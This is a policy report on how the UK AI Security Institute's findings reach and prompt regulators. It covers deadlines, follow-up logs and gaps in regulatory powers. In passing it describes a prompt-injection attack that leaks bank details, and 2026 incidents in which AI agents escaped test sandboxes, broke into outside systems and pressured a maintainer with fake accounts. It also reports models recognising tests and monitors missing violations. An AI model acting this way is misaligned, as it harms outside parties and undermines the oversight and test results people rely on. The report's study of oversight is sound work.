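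A second test helps most when it has a different design. Suppose, for illustration, that one test in ten has a hidden fault that makes its result wrong. If a second body reruns the same test, it repeats any fault, and the risk of a wrong result stays at 10%. If it builds its own test independently, the chance that both are faulty falls to 1%. Running Zero Energy a hundred more times would not have corrected the wrongly configured router, whereas Irregular's separate tests of GPT-6 Astra produced less alarming results.

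A regulator should accept an existing result when it only wants to ask firms questions. It should pay for an independent test before an expensive or irreversible step, such as a ban, or if it has reason to doubt the original tester's independence.

### One finding and three regulators

Suppose a messaging company launches an assistant that reads users' messages and attached files, which often include bank statements. AISI finds that a stranger can get the assistant to forward a user's account details by sending the user a message with hidden instructions. The attack works in 14 of 50 attempts (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 42%).

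The ICO has a claim because the assistant leaks personal data. The FCA has one because criminals could use the details to defraud bank customers. Ofcom has one because the stranger's message is content that one user sends to another, and the Online Safety Act requires services to deal with fraud.

The ICO should lead, because the leak causes the other harms and the ICO can order the company to stop the leak. In urgent cases the order can take effect 24 hours after the company receives it. The ICO also has some recent experience of this work. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed their data practices, and that one of its officials warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

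| Body | What it does | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Sends the finding and test logs to all three regulators on the same day | Deciding whether anyone broke the law |
| ICO (lead) | Questions the company and, if necessary, orders it to switch the feature off | Contact with banks |
| FCA | Asks banks to watch for fraud on affected accounts and warn customers | Investigating the messaging company |
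| Ofcom | Checks whether the company's risk assessment covers messages of this kind | The leak itself |

The three regulators should confirm this division within two working days. If they can't agree, the ICO should start anyway, because the leak is continuing. The ICO can demand only information it needs for its own work, so Ofcom may have to send a separate request. The two can still agree on deadlines and avoid asking the same question twice. Each regulator keeps its own powers. If the ICO has taken no visible step after ten working days and has not explained why, the FCA and Ofcom should go ahead without it, as the Bundeskartellamt could have done under the Meta ruling.

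When the company reports a fix, AISI should repeat its 50 attempts, and ICO staff should write new messages, because the developer may have blocked only the messages it has seen. Even if all 50 of AISI's attempts fail, the true success rate could be as high as 7%, which is far too high for a service where criminals can send thousands of messages. After 500 failed attempts in a row, the upper limit would be about 0.7%. The ICO should decide what rate it will tolerate before it sees the results.

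## Getting a regulator to respond

No British law requires a regulator to respond to a finding from AISI. A supervisor can file the finding and forget it, and nobody outside the two offices will know. Other bodies without enforcement powers have the same problem. The arrangements below all put some pressure on the recipient, but only the first two require a regulator to reply.

| Mechanism | Legal basis | Who has to answer | Deadline |
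|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation by the US transport accident investigator | Title 49 of the US Code, section 1135 | Secretary of Transportation | 90 days |
| UK super-complaint | Enterprise Act 2002, section 11, and similar laws for other regulators | The regulator that receives it | 90 days |
| NCSC framework for cyber security | Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, through regulators' guidance | Companies, to their regulator | Each regulator sets its own |
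| Alert by the EU's scientific panel | AI Act, Article 90 | Nobody; the Commission may act | None in the Act |

### Recommendations that require a reply

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, whose agencies it would often have to criticise, and made it independent in 1974.

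When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must say in writing whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none of it. The reply must give a timetable for any recommendation the department accepts and reasons for any refusal. The Army, the states and private companies also receive recommendations, but this duty does not apply to them.

The NTSB then grades the response. Each new recommendation starts as "Open–Await Response", according to NTSB's *Status Explanation*. Staff evaluate the reply, and the board members approve a grade. The NTSB can grade a response unacceptable if it wants the recipient to reconsider or if the recipient is acting too slowly, so an agency can't protect its record by agreeing and then doing nothing. Regulators publish these grades too. PHMSA, the American pipeline regulator, said on its web page *NTSB Safety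 Recommendations* that the law required it to respond, and listed the six classifications an open recommendation could have. Every year the NTSB also reports to Congress on the recommendations to the department that it has closed as unacceptable.

The NTSB has issued about 15,700 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them as acceptable, according to its *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*. On 30 September 2025, 1,143 were still open. About 1,700 were closed some other way if the 82% is a share of all recommendations, or about 2,600 if it is a share of closed ones only. The rate stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% every year from 1988 to 2008, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). Because it is so steady, it is probably a running total, which would hide a bad year.

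The rate also doesn't measure how quickly regulators act. The NTSB first called for automatic systems to stop trains before a collision in 1970, after a head-on crash in Connecticut. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020, 50 years after the recommendation. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an investigation of aviation safety, found that agencies eventually adopt most recommendations but leave hundreds waiting for years while they debate whether the benefits justify the costs.

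An Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. That March the NTSB issued urgent recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The final report in January 2026 made 50 more recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army, and the response to these was slower. Six months later the NTSB's chair was still pressing for action and insisted that all 50 were necessary to prevent another such accident (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). The Senate and the House had passed different bills, and Homendy wanted them to settle the differences over the summer, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*.

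The early recommendations were few and urgent, and the secretary could carry them out under existing powers, while the later ones were numerous and enacting them depended partly on Congress. AISI should expect a similar difference between asking a supervisor to question banks this month and asking for a new rule.

The NTSB also succeeds partly because its recommendations usually follow a crash that the public remembers, whereas AISI's findings mostly concern harm that has not happened yet. A duty to reply would still help AISI, because a regulator that has to give written reasons for doing nothing must at least read the finding. Britain already has a similar duty. When a coroner reports that a death could have been prevented, the organisation that receives the report must reply within 56 days. Parliament could give regulators the same duty towards AISI in a short clause.

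### The super-complaint

A super-complaint is a complaint by a consumer body that the government has designated to make them, such as Which? or Citizens Advice. It must argue that some feature of a UK market is, or appears to be, significantly harming consumers. The CMA must then publish a response within 90 days, explaining whether it will act, what it proposes to do and why. The FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator have similar duties under other Acts.

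In September 2018 Citizens Advice complained to the CMA about the "loyalty penalty", the higher prices that companies charge customers who don't switch. The complaint covered five markets, including mobile phones, mortgages and home insurance. The CMA answered in 82 days and made recommendations to other regulators and the government. Since January 2022 the FCA has banned home and motor insurers from quoting renewing customers more than new ones. The FCA was already examining insurance prices, so Citizens Advice deserves only part of the credit for the ban.

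A regulator may reply promptly and still refuse the request. In September 2016 Which? asked the Payment Systems Regulator to make banks do more for customers whom criminals had tricked into transferring money. The regulator replied that December, within the deadline, but did not make banks liable for the losses. Compulsory reimbursement began in October 2024, eight years after the complaint.

AISI could not become a designated body, because it represents the government, not consumers. But a consumer body can attach AISI's published results to its own complaint. The finding would have to show harm to consumers in a market, which rules out most results from tests run with safeguards off. A measurement of how often a chatbot on sale encourages self-harm would be much more useful.

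Since the end of 2025, the Online Safety Act has let bodies that represent users or the public complain to Ofcom about risks on regulated services. A children's charity could use this route to complain about a chatbot that falls within the Act. AISI would not control the timing or the argument, but it could make the complaint easier to write by publishing the number of attempts, the product version and any prompts it used that are safe to release.

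### A framework that regulators adopt

The NCSC cannot fine a power station for weak security, but its Cyber Assessment Framework shapes how several regulators judge operators' security. The NCSC published the framework in 2018, when the Network and Information Systems Regulations came into force. The regulations require operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures but do not specify them. Regulators therefore needed a common way to judge those measures, which the framework provided.

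The framework's four objectives are managing risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them, and limiting the damage. These contain 14 principles, which divide into more specific outcomes. An assessor uses a list of signs of good and bad practice to mark each outcome as achieved, not achieved or, in some cases, partly achieved. Each regulator decides which outcomes its companies must reach and by when. Operators must have regard to their regulator's guidance, so the NCSC's technical judgement carries legal weight once a regulator adopts it.

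Regulators in energy, drinking water and aviation have built the framework into their work, and the government has used it to check its own departments since 2023. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that independent assessors had used it to examine 58 critical government systems and found significant gaps. The common framework made weaknesses visible and comparable, but it was up to departments to fix them. In November 2026, an AI-assisted attack forced some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline.

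This mechanism reduces the risk that a regulator won't respond, because it has already agreed to use the NCSC's work before a warning arrives. But the framework changes slowly. The NCSC revised it in April 2024 and again in August 2025, when it added more on AI-related risks. Open-weight models could have caught up with a closed model at least twice in those 16 months. AISI should use this route for lasting lessons, such as the need for people who can respond to an alert at night, and send individual test results separately.

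AISI may soon have its own documents for regulators to adopt. In October the AI minister said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that the institute would have a significant role in shaping international technical standards. The government has since promised that AISI will publish details of new standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. If those standards describe how to test a model, the FCA or the MHRA could require firms to show results that meet them. The NCSC's experience suggests that AISI should write them with at least one regulator that intends to use them.

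### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act set up a panel of independent experts to advise the Commission's AI Office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for posing systemic risk. The alert has to give the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the developer.

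The Commission then informs the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, and may use its powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or order changes. The Act does not require the Commission to investigate or to tell the public why it has not. The panel can also ask the Commission to require a developer to provide information the experts need for their work, but the Commission can refuse.

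It is uncertain whether the panel has ever sent an alert. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish alerts, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence that it hasn't. An alert would have had much less force before August 2026, when the Commission gained its power to fine developers. The Commission is reportedly planning to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, but those plans followed the companies' own disclosures and didn't need an alert.

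Unlike AISI, the panel reports directly to an enforcer. But its route provides less accountability than a super-complaint, because the panel isn't guaranteed published reasons as a consumer body would be. A British version should combine a direct route to the enforcer with a public answer by a set date.

### From a test in April to a statement in May

The nearest thing to a prompt response to an AISI result is the joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury published on 15 May 2026. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones, an earlier AISI test network. The statement came at most six and a half weeks later, much less time than the DRCF's advice service took to handle a single query.

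The FCA's copy of the statement opens with a strong claim, that the models' cyber capabilities "are already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and scale and lower cost. It then sets out what firms should be doing in five areas:

1. Governance: boards and senior managers should understand the risks, spend money accordingly, pay attention to systems that suppliers no longer support, and consider whether they have the right insurance.
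2. Vulnerabilities: firms should find, rank and fix weaknesses faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate.
3. Third parties: firms should know which outside software and services they depend on, including open-source software, and be ready to fix large numbers of flaws that others discover.
4. Protection: firms should control access, secure their networks and data, and consider automated defences that can keep pace with an AI-driven attack.
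5. Response and recovery: firms should be able to restore services quickly, and should consider the good practice that the regulators published in October 2025.

The body of the statement does not mention AISI. It refers firms to the NCSC and to the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), where the financial industry and the authorities work together on disruption. CMORG had held a webinar on frontier AI the day before. The authorities may well have had AISI's April result in mind, and the NCSC may have passed it on, but a reader cannot tell. The claim about skilled practitioners also goes further than that result and leaves out its conditions. In AISI's test, Mythos failed seven of its ten attempts on a network with weak defences.

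The statement introduces no new expectations, as a footnote confirms. That probably helps explain the speed, since the regulators had no new rule to consult on. The statement still has value. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) interprets it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. A bank that ignored it and then suffered such an attack would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

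On the public record, the statement does not reach even level one, acknowledgement, because a response counts only if it rests on an identifiable finding and the statement names none. If officials used AISI's work in drafting it, it is actually level two, use in guidance, because it is guidance from bodies with enforcement power and level two does not require new rules. If the April test has since led supervisors to ask banks how fast they patch their systems, the response is level three, but only the supervisors and the banks know whether that has happened.

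The statement contains neither a figure nor a deadline, so nobody can later check whether firms did what it asked. One more sentence could have given a figure, for example that AISI had found a model able to take over a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. The authorities could also have asked firms to report by a certain date how long they take to fix an urgent flaw. AISI should offer the authorities sentences like these whenever it hears that they are drafting a statement, and ask CMORG for a regular place on its agenda.

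### The letter to the Prime Minister

When a regulator does not respond or a problem is too big for it, an institute can go to ministers. AISI's directors did this publicly in a letter to Burnham on 29 November 2026. The letter was about using AI to build better AI, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop their successors without human involvement.

Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the first passage, AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". The second was the warning that capabilities could outpace oversight. The letter also reported "significant limitations" in current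 safety techniques and no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times.

The evidence came from AISI's own tests and from the companies. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI had once found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Task length grows about 2.8 times in a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.3 times if it doubles every five.

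A German blog gave a longer account of the letter, mixed with its own opinions. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the letter reported that:

- models lead 26% of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February;
- about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and people review only about 50 of the 100,000 or so records that an automated monitor flags;
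- GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was under test in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them;
- the same model, when checking another model's behaviour, missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning;
- companies use their most capable models internally for months before any outside body tests them.

The last point affects all regulators, because most of their powers apply only once a company puts a product on the market. The figures on flagged records also show that a regulator would learn little by asking whether a company monitors its agents, and would need to ask how many of the alerts a human reads.

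The letter seems to have asked for little. The passages Burnham read out describe a danger but don't request a decision, and ai-monitor's account mentions no specific request. On the same day, the AI Security Institute put its practical suggestions in a separate document, the *Technical primer*, which covers what developers could do about the automation of AI research and what evidence would help governments and the public track it.

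Burnham responded within a day. He asked AISI to publish the letter, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and proposed four principles for an agreement among the G20 countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The principles are that people can control AI, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. He also wrote to the Liaison Committee (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). The government does not appear to have published a written reply to AISI.

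A four-page letter probably wouldn't normally get this much attention. AISI dated the letter Sunday, but Burnham had already talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the same risks on Saturday, and he told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. The letter looks like part of a planned announcement. An institute that sends ministers an unexpected and unwelcome letter should not expect an answer by the next afternoon.

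The announcement also gave no task to any sector regulator. Its most specific commitment on AI safety, the new standards, is AISI's responsibility. Ministers can change the law, provide funding and put a question on the international agenda, but they cannot tell an independent regulator to open a case against a particular company. Escalating to ministers therefore works best when a regulator lacks powers or budget, and is a poor way to get Ofcom to reply about one chatbot.

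After the first passage, Burnham added in his own words that the prospect of recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months", but The Straits Times attributed the remark to AISI in its report on the letter. People will quote the most dramatic version of a finding, and AISI can correct them only if the exact text is public, as it was here within hours.

### A follow-up procedure for an institute

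AISI could run a procedure of its own without new law, using the best parts of the mechanisms above. It would have five steps.

AISI should write to one named senior person who can make the decision, and copy in the official who will do the work. The letter should ask one question that the regulator can answer yes or no, with reasons. For example, it could ask "Will you ask the largest banks how quickly a person responds to an alert?" instead of "Please consider these results".

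The second is a deadline. For example, on 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had hacked the platform Hugging Face in July. In the letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked him specific questions, requested a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish both letters. AISI could ask for an acknowledgement within two working days and an answer within 14 days if the matter is urgent. For everything else, a 90-day deadline would match the NTSB's and the super-complaint's, and would still end at least a month before open-weight models are likely to catch up.

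The third is a public log. Each entry gives the date, the regulator, the general subject, the deadline and the current status. AISI can leave out the developer's name and the method where confidentiality requires it. Five statuses would be enough: awaiting a reply, reply received, action under way, overdue and closed. A regulator that is questioning banks in confidence could let AISI record only "used in supervision", which would make it possible to count the least visible kind of response for the first time.

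AISI should show the regulator each log entry a few days before publishing it. Otherwise, regulators may feel ambushed and stop talking to AISI informally. Some will object anyway, and AISI can't force them to take part, so it should start with one or two that agree to the deadlines in a memorandum and use the log to show that they respond.

The fourth is escalation in fixed steps, so that AISI doesn't have to decide each time whether to risk annoying a colleague. The day after a deadline passes, the log changes to "overdue" and AISI's director writes to the head of the regulator. Three weeks later, AISI informs the responsible minister and the relevant Commons committee. The timetable for the Zero Energy result might look like this.

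| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December | AISI asks the head of the Prudential Regulation Authority whether supervisors will question banks about detection and recovery |
| 3 December | Acknowledgement due |
| 15 December | Answer due |
| 16 December | If there is no answer, AISI marks the entry overdue and writes to the Governor of the Bank of England |
| 6 January 2027 | If there is still none, AISI informs the Treasury and the Commons Treasury Committee |
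| 31 January | The finding expires, and AISI renews, revises or withdraws it |

With a 90-day deadline the answer would not have been due until 1 March, a month after the finding expired.

If AISI tests 12 models a year, and each test produces three findings that each go to two regulators, it will have 72 entries to follow. At four hours each, that is 288 hours, or only about eight weeks of one person's time. AISI should avoid adding more entries. The NTSB, which issued 131 recommendations in 2025, has 416 employees and a division that does little except follow up its recommendations, yet more than a thousand are still open.

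In the last step, AISI rather than the regulator should decide when to close an entry, and should record one of four reasons: the regulator acted, it declined and explained why, later events made the finding irrelevant, or AISI withdrew the finding. If the regulator acted, the entry should also state which of the four levels the response reached. A reasoned refusal is a legitimate outcome. The FCA may know, for example, that banks already have the protection AISI thought was missing, and the log should then say so. A promise to act should not close an entry, because acting can take a year. A company's report that it has fixed a flaw should not close one either until AISI has retested the product.

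## What to do when no regulator has the power to act

A follow-up procedure works only if some regulator has the power to act on the finding. No regulator has that power when AISI finds that a model helps with biological weapons. AISI should then find out why regulators cannot act, because the remedy depends on the reason.

### Five kinds of gap

Regulatory gaps come in five kinds:

1. No law: the conduct breaks no rule that a regulator enforces.
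2. No reach: a rule exists, but the regulator cannot apply it to a developer abroad.
3. Too late: the power starts only after somebody has suffered harm, or after the product is on sale.
4. No staff: the regulator has the power but nobody to use it.
5. Unclear remits: several bodies have a claim, and each waits for another.

The attack that took some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline in November is an example of the first kind. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does not cover government departments. After the attack, ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should cover government services, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

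Lack of staff is the oldest problem of the five. Narayan, the AI minister, said at Imperial College in October that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills (Narayan).

An institute can usually identify the gap from the answer it gets when it asks a regulator to act.

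| The regulator's answer | Gap | What would close it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No Act covers this." | No law | A new duty or offence | Parliament |
| "We can't enforce the Act against a company in California." | No reach | A UK representative, a foreign regulator's help, or a contract | Parliament, other regulators, buyers |
| "We can act once somebody has been hurt." | Too late | A power to inspect or stop the activity earlier | Parliament |
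| "It's ours, but nobody is free." | No staff | Money or seconded staff | The Treasury, or AISI itself |
| "We thought Ofcom had it." | Unclear remits | A named lead | The regulators, or ministers by letter |

An institute can help to close the last two gaps within weeks, without going to Parliament. Campaigning for a new law would waste years if the regulator only needed two analysts.

### Who acted on the 2026 incidents

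In the summer of 2026, AI agents in several hacking tests went beyond their tasks and acted against real people and companies. Three of these cases show how the gaps combine.

In an incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). Nobody was harmed. AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in all, by models from both Anthropic and OpenAI (Abdullahi, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, 2026).

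The police may have had grounds to act, but under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 a person commits an offence only if they know the access is unauthorised. A model is not a person, and AISI's staff had not asked for the attack. The ICO would have had grounds to act if the agents had taken personal data. No regulator is responsible for the safety of AI testing as such, and none appears to have opened a case.

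AISI therefore dealt with the incident itself, with help from the NCSC. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests. Most testing resumed around 1 October, about two months after AISI published its incident report, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

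AISI reacted responsibly and published much more than any law required. But it also decided for itself when testing was safe enough to resume, whereas the operator of a British nuclear reactor needs its regulator's consent to start up again after a periodic shutdown.

The second case was more serious. During cyber tests in July, OpenAI's models escaped through weaknesses in the environment that was meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, through a flaw its makers did not know about (Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the third case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

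| Incident | Who knew early on | Authorities with a claim | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | AISI, Anthropic, then the public | Police; ICO if agents took personal data | AISI, with the NCSC's help |
| OpenAI's models in Hugging Face | The two companies, then the public | Police; California; European Commission | European Commission |
| Anthropic's model in three organisations | Anthropic, then the public | Police; California; European Commission | European Commission |

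California's 2025 law on frontier models might not have applied. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if somebody dies or is injured. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could fairly have argued that a break-out during a hacking test does not qualify. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One of those choices is how broadly to read this definition.

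UK law had three gaps in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. No British law required the companies to contain a model during tests, any such law would have had to apply in San Francisco, and the existing computer crime laws apply only after a break-in. The most visible British response to the Hugging Face attack was a letter from a Commons committee chair asking the minister what he knew.

### The European Commission's first cases

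The Commission was better placed to act. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can do so in stages, starting with a request for documents and ending with an order or a fine.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news on 14 October that the AI Office had started using these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office some documents, but it judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)).

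On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies, which could open that month or slip into January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Even if the cases opened in December, they would begin about five months after the break-ins.

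Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree on whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The companies' best argument is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Legislators wanted researchers to be free to experiment, and a hacking test in a closed environment is a clear example of the work they wanted to protect. If the exclusion did not apply, a developer might run fewer safety tests for fear that a bad result would bring a fine.

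The same article says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The models ended up in real companies' systems, so the Commission could argue that the tests had become real-world tests. The developers can answer that the Act defines such testing as deliberate testing outside a laboratory or simulation, and that their models escaped by accident. The developers seem to have the stronger argument.

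However, the Commission has two other arguments. First, the exclusion ends when a model goes on the market, so it would not protect tests on a model customers could already use. Second, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as its sale. A developer that runs dangerous tests on its next model in a poorly secured environment may be failing in its duties for the one it already sells. The outcome may therefore depend on which models escaped and when each went on sale.

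The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so OpenAI could argue that a later fine would be retroactive. The information requests avoid this problem because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if a court rules out a fine for the break-in itself.

Like California's law, the EU's reporting rules are weakest on near misses, which an inspector would most want to hear about. Developers must report serious incidents, but the Act defines these by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in without such results may not count.

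### What the two parliamentary committees proposed

The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September that the law on AI is patchy and that "no single body co-ordinates" its regulation. It backs up its call for an AI bill with 20 formal recommendations, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, which include:

- lighter duties for low-risk systems, such as tools for planning social events, and stricter duties for risky ones;
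- approval in advance for systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
- a ban on AI that uses subliminal techniques or infers people's emotions;
- an independent regulator that can take systems off the market;
- broad principles in the Act and the details in codes of practice, which are quicker to update.

The committee would also ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, including by evading human control. This ban would close the gap on biological weapons more completely than any other proposal. But somebody would have to decide whether it covered a given model, and the evidence would probably have to come from tests like AISI's. Developers would then have a strong reason to dispute every test, and they would end up challenging AISI's confidence intervals in court.

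The government's reply was due by 14 November. Three days later it still had not published one.

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, starts from AI security and trade instead of human rights. It warns that AISI "is not a regulator" and identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable.
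2. AISI has no statutory right of access to models.
3. Nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Developers face too few controls on training, on containment and on using models internally before release.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Developers need not report incidents.
7. No authority can restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
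9. People who suffer harm have inadequate routes to compensation.
10. Whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

The fourth and sixth gaps matter most for the summer's incidents. A rule on containment would have let an inspector examine OpenAI's test environment before July. A duty to report would have required OpenAI to tell British officials about the break-in within a fixed time. Closing the seventh gap would have helped less, because a power to halt deployment would not cover tests of an unreleased model unless Parliament worded it broadly.

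Most of the ten concern missing laws or powers that come too late. The committee does discuss skills and wants the government to keep refreshing its expertise, but the list is less clear about what a regulator with good powers and no analysts should do. The EHRC would gain little from most of the ten.

The committee thinks no single approach will be enough and proposes five together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most useful of these for AISI, because Parliament cannot list every dangerous ability in advance and a general duty would cover those AISI discovers later. But the duty is vague, so a regulator would have to write codes explaining what counts as enough prevention, as Ofcom did for online safety.

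The two reports also differ on who should judge the risks. The human rights committee wants an independent regulator, while the business committee says the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The business committee is right that the government should set the general threshold, because that is a political choice. But ministers who are also courting a company's investment would find it hard to make an impartial decision about that company's model.

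### The bill the government promised in 2024

Ministers had already accepted part of this argument. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 said the government would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the planned legislation would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

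Neither happened. Ministers put the bill off several times, and the promise lapsed when that session of Parliament ended. By October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese). Narayan said in his speech that month, "We will legislate wherever necessary", but did not commit to an AI bill. In his announcement of 30 November, Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and seek an international agreement, but did not mention an AI bill.

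The main reason for hesitating is economic. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker said the UK fears impeding growth and points to Europe as a place where regulation has damaged innovation. The speaker rejected the idea that the UK must choose between regulation and innovation, and noted that the government was already legislating across sectors on cyber security (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Narayan made a related point when he told a parliamentary committee that the UK will benefit from AI only if people trust it enough to adopt it (UK Parliament).

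### Who should get new powers

Supporters of a new regulator, with AISI as its technical adviser, can point to findings that currently have no recipient. This single body would receive them, could approve or stop a release, and would be to blame if it did nothing. AISI would keep testing without having to judge anyone.

The strongest objection to setting up a new regulator is the time it takes. Ministers published their white paper on online harms in April 2019, and companies' first duties under the Online Safety Act took effect almost six years later, in March 2025. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. AISI's tests suggest that open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones within months. Supporters can fairly reply that the delay is a reason to start now, and that Parliament could give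 the first powers to an existing regulator while it sets up the new one.

A new regulator would also have trouble reaching foreign developers. A British power over training and internal testing would in practice apply mainly to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Powers over sales to British customers would treat companies more equally, but they would apply too late to prevent an escape during testing.

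Giving powers to AISI would be quicker than setting up a separate regulator. AISI already has the staff, the test networks and working relationships with developers, and Parliament could give it a right to demand models and incident reports in a few clauses. Those who prefer a separate regulator worry that AISI would be judging its own evidence. AISI also belongs to the prime minister's office, so a decision to fine a company would look like the prime minister's decision. After July, any rule on containing agents would also have to apply to AISI, which cannot credibly inspect itself.

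AISI does not seem to want such powers. In October it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence, and other bodies decide what to do about its recommendations. AISI could similarly have a right to obtain models, logs and incident reports, while a separate regulator had the power to stop a release or impose a fine. Developers would be more guarded with AISI if it could demand evidence, but less so than if it also had those enforcement powers.

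A statutory body to coordinate the existing regulators would be cheaper and less controversial. It could name a lead regulator for each finding, set deadlines and report to Parliament on findings that no regulator took up. This would work when Ofcom and the ICO are each waiting for the other to act on a finding. But it would add no new powers, so the 13 regulators would still have no power over biological risk. The body would suit the UK best as a supplement to a new power, or as the first stage of a new regulator.

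AISI proposed voluntary standards in the same October paper. It thinks recent progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It plans to work out best practice with developers and others, which could later inform formal technical standards. Voluntary practice may be the only option this year for risks that emerge during development, since hardly any regulator has power over a company's internal work. A standard can also change within months, and laboratories in any country can choose to follow it.

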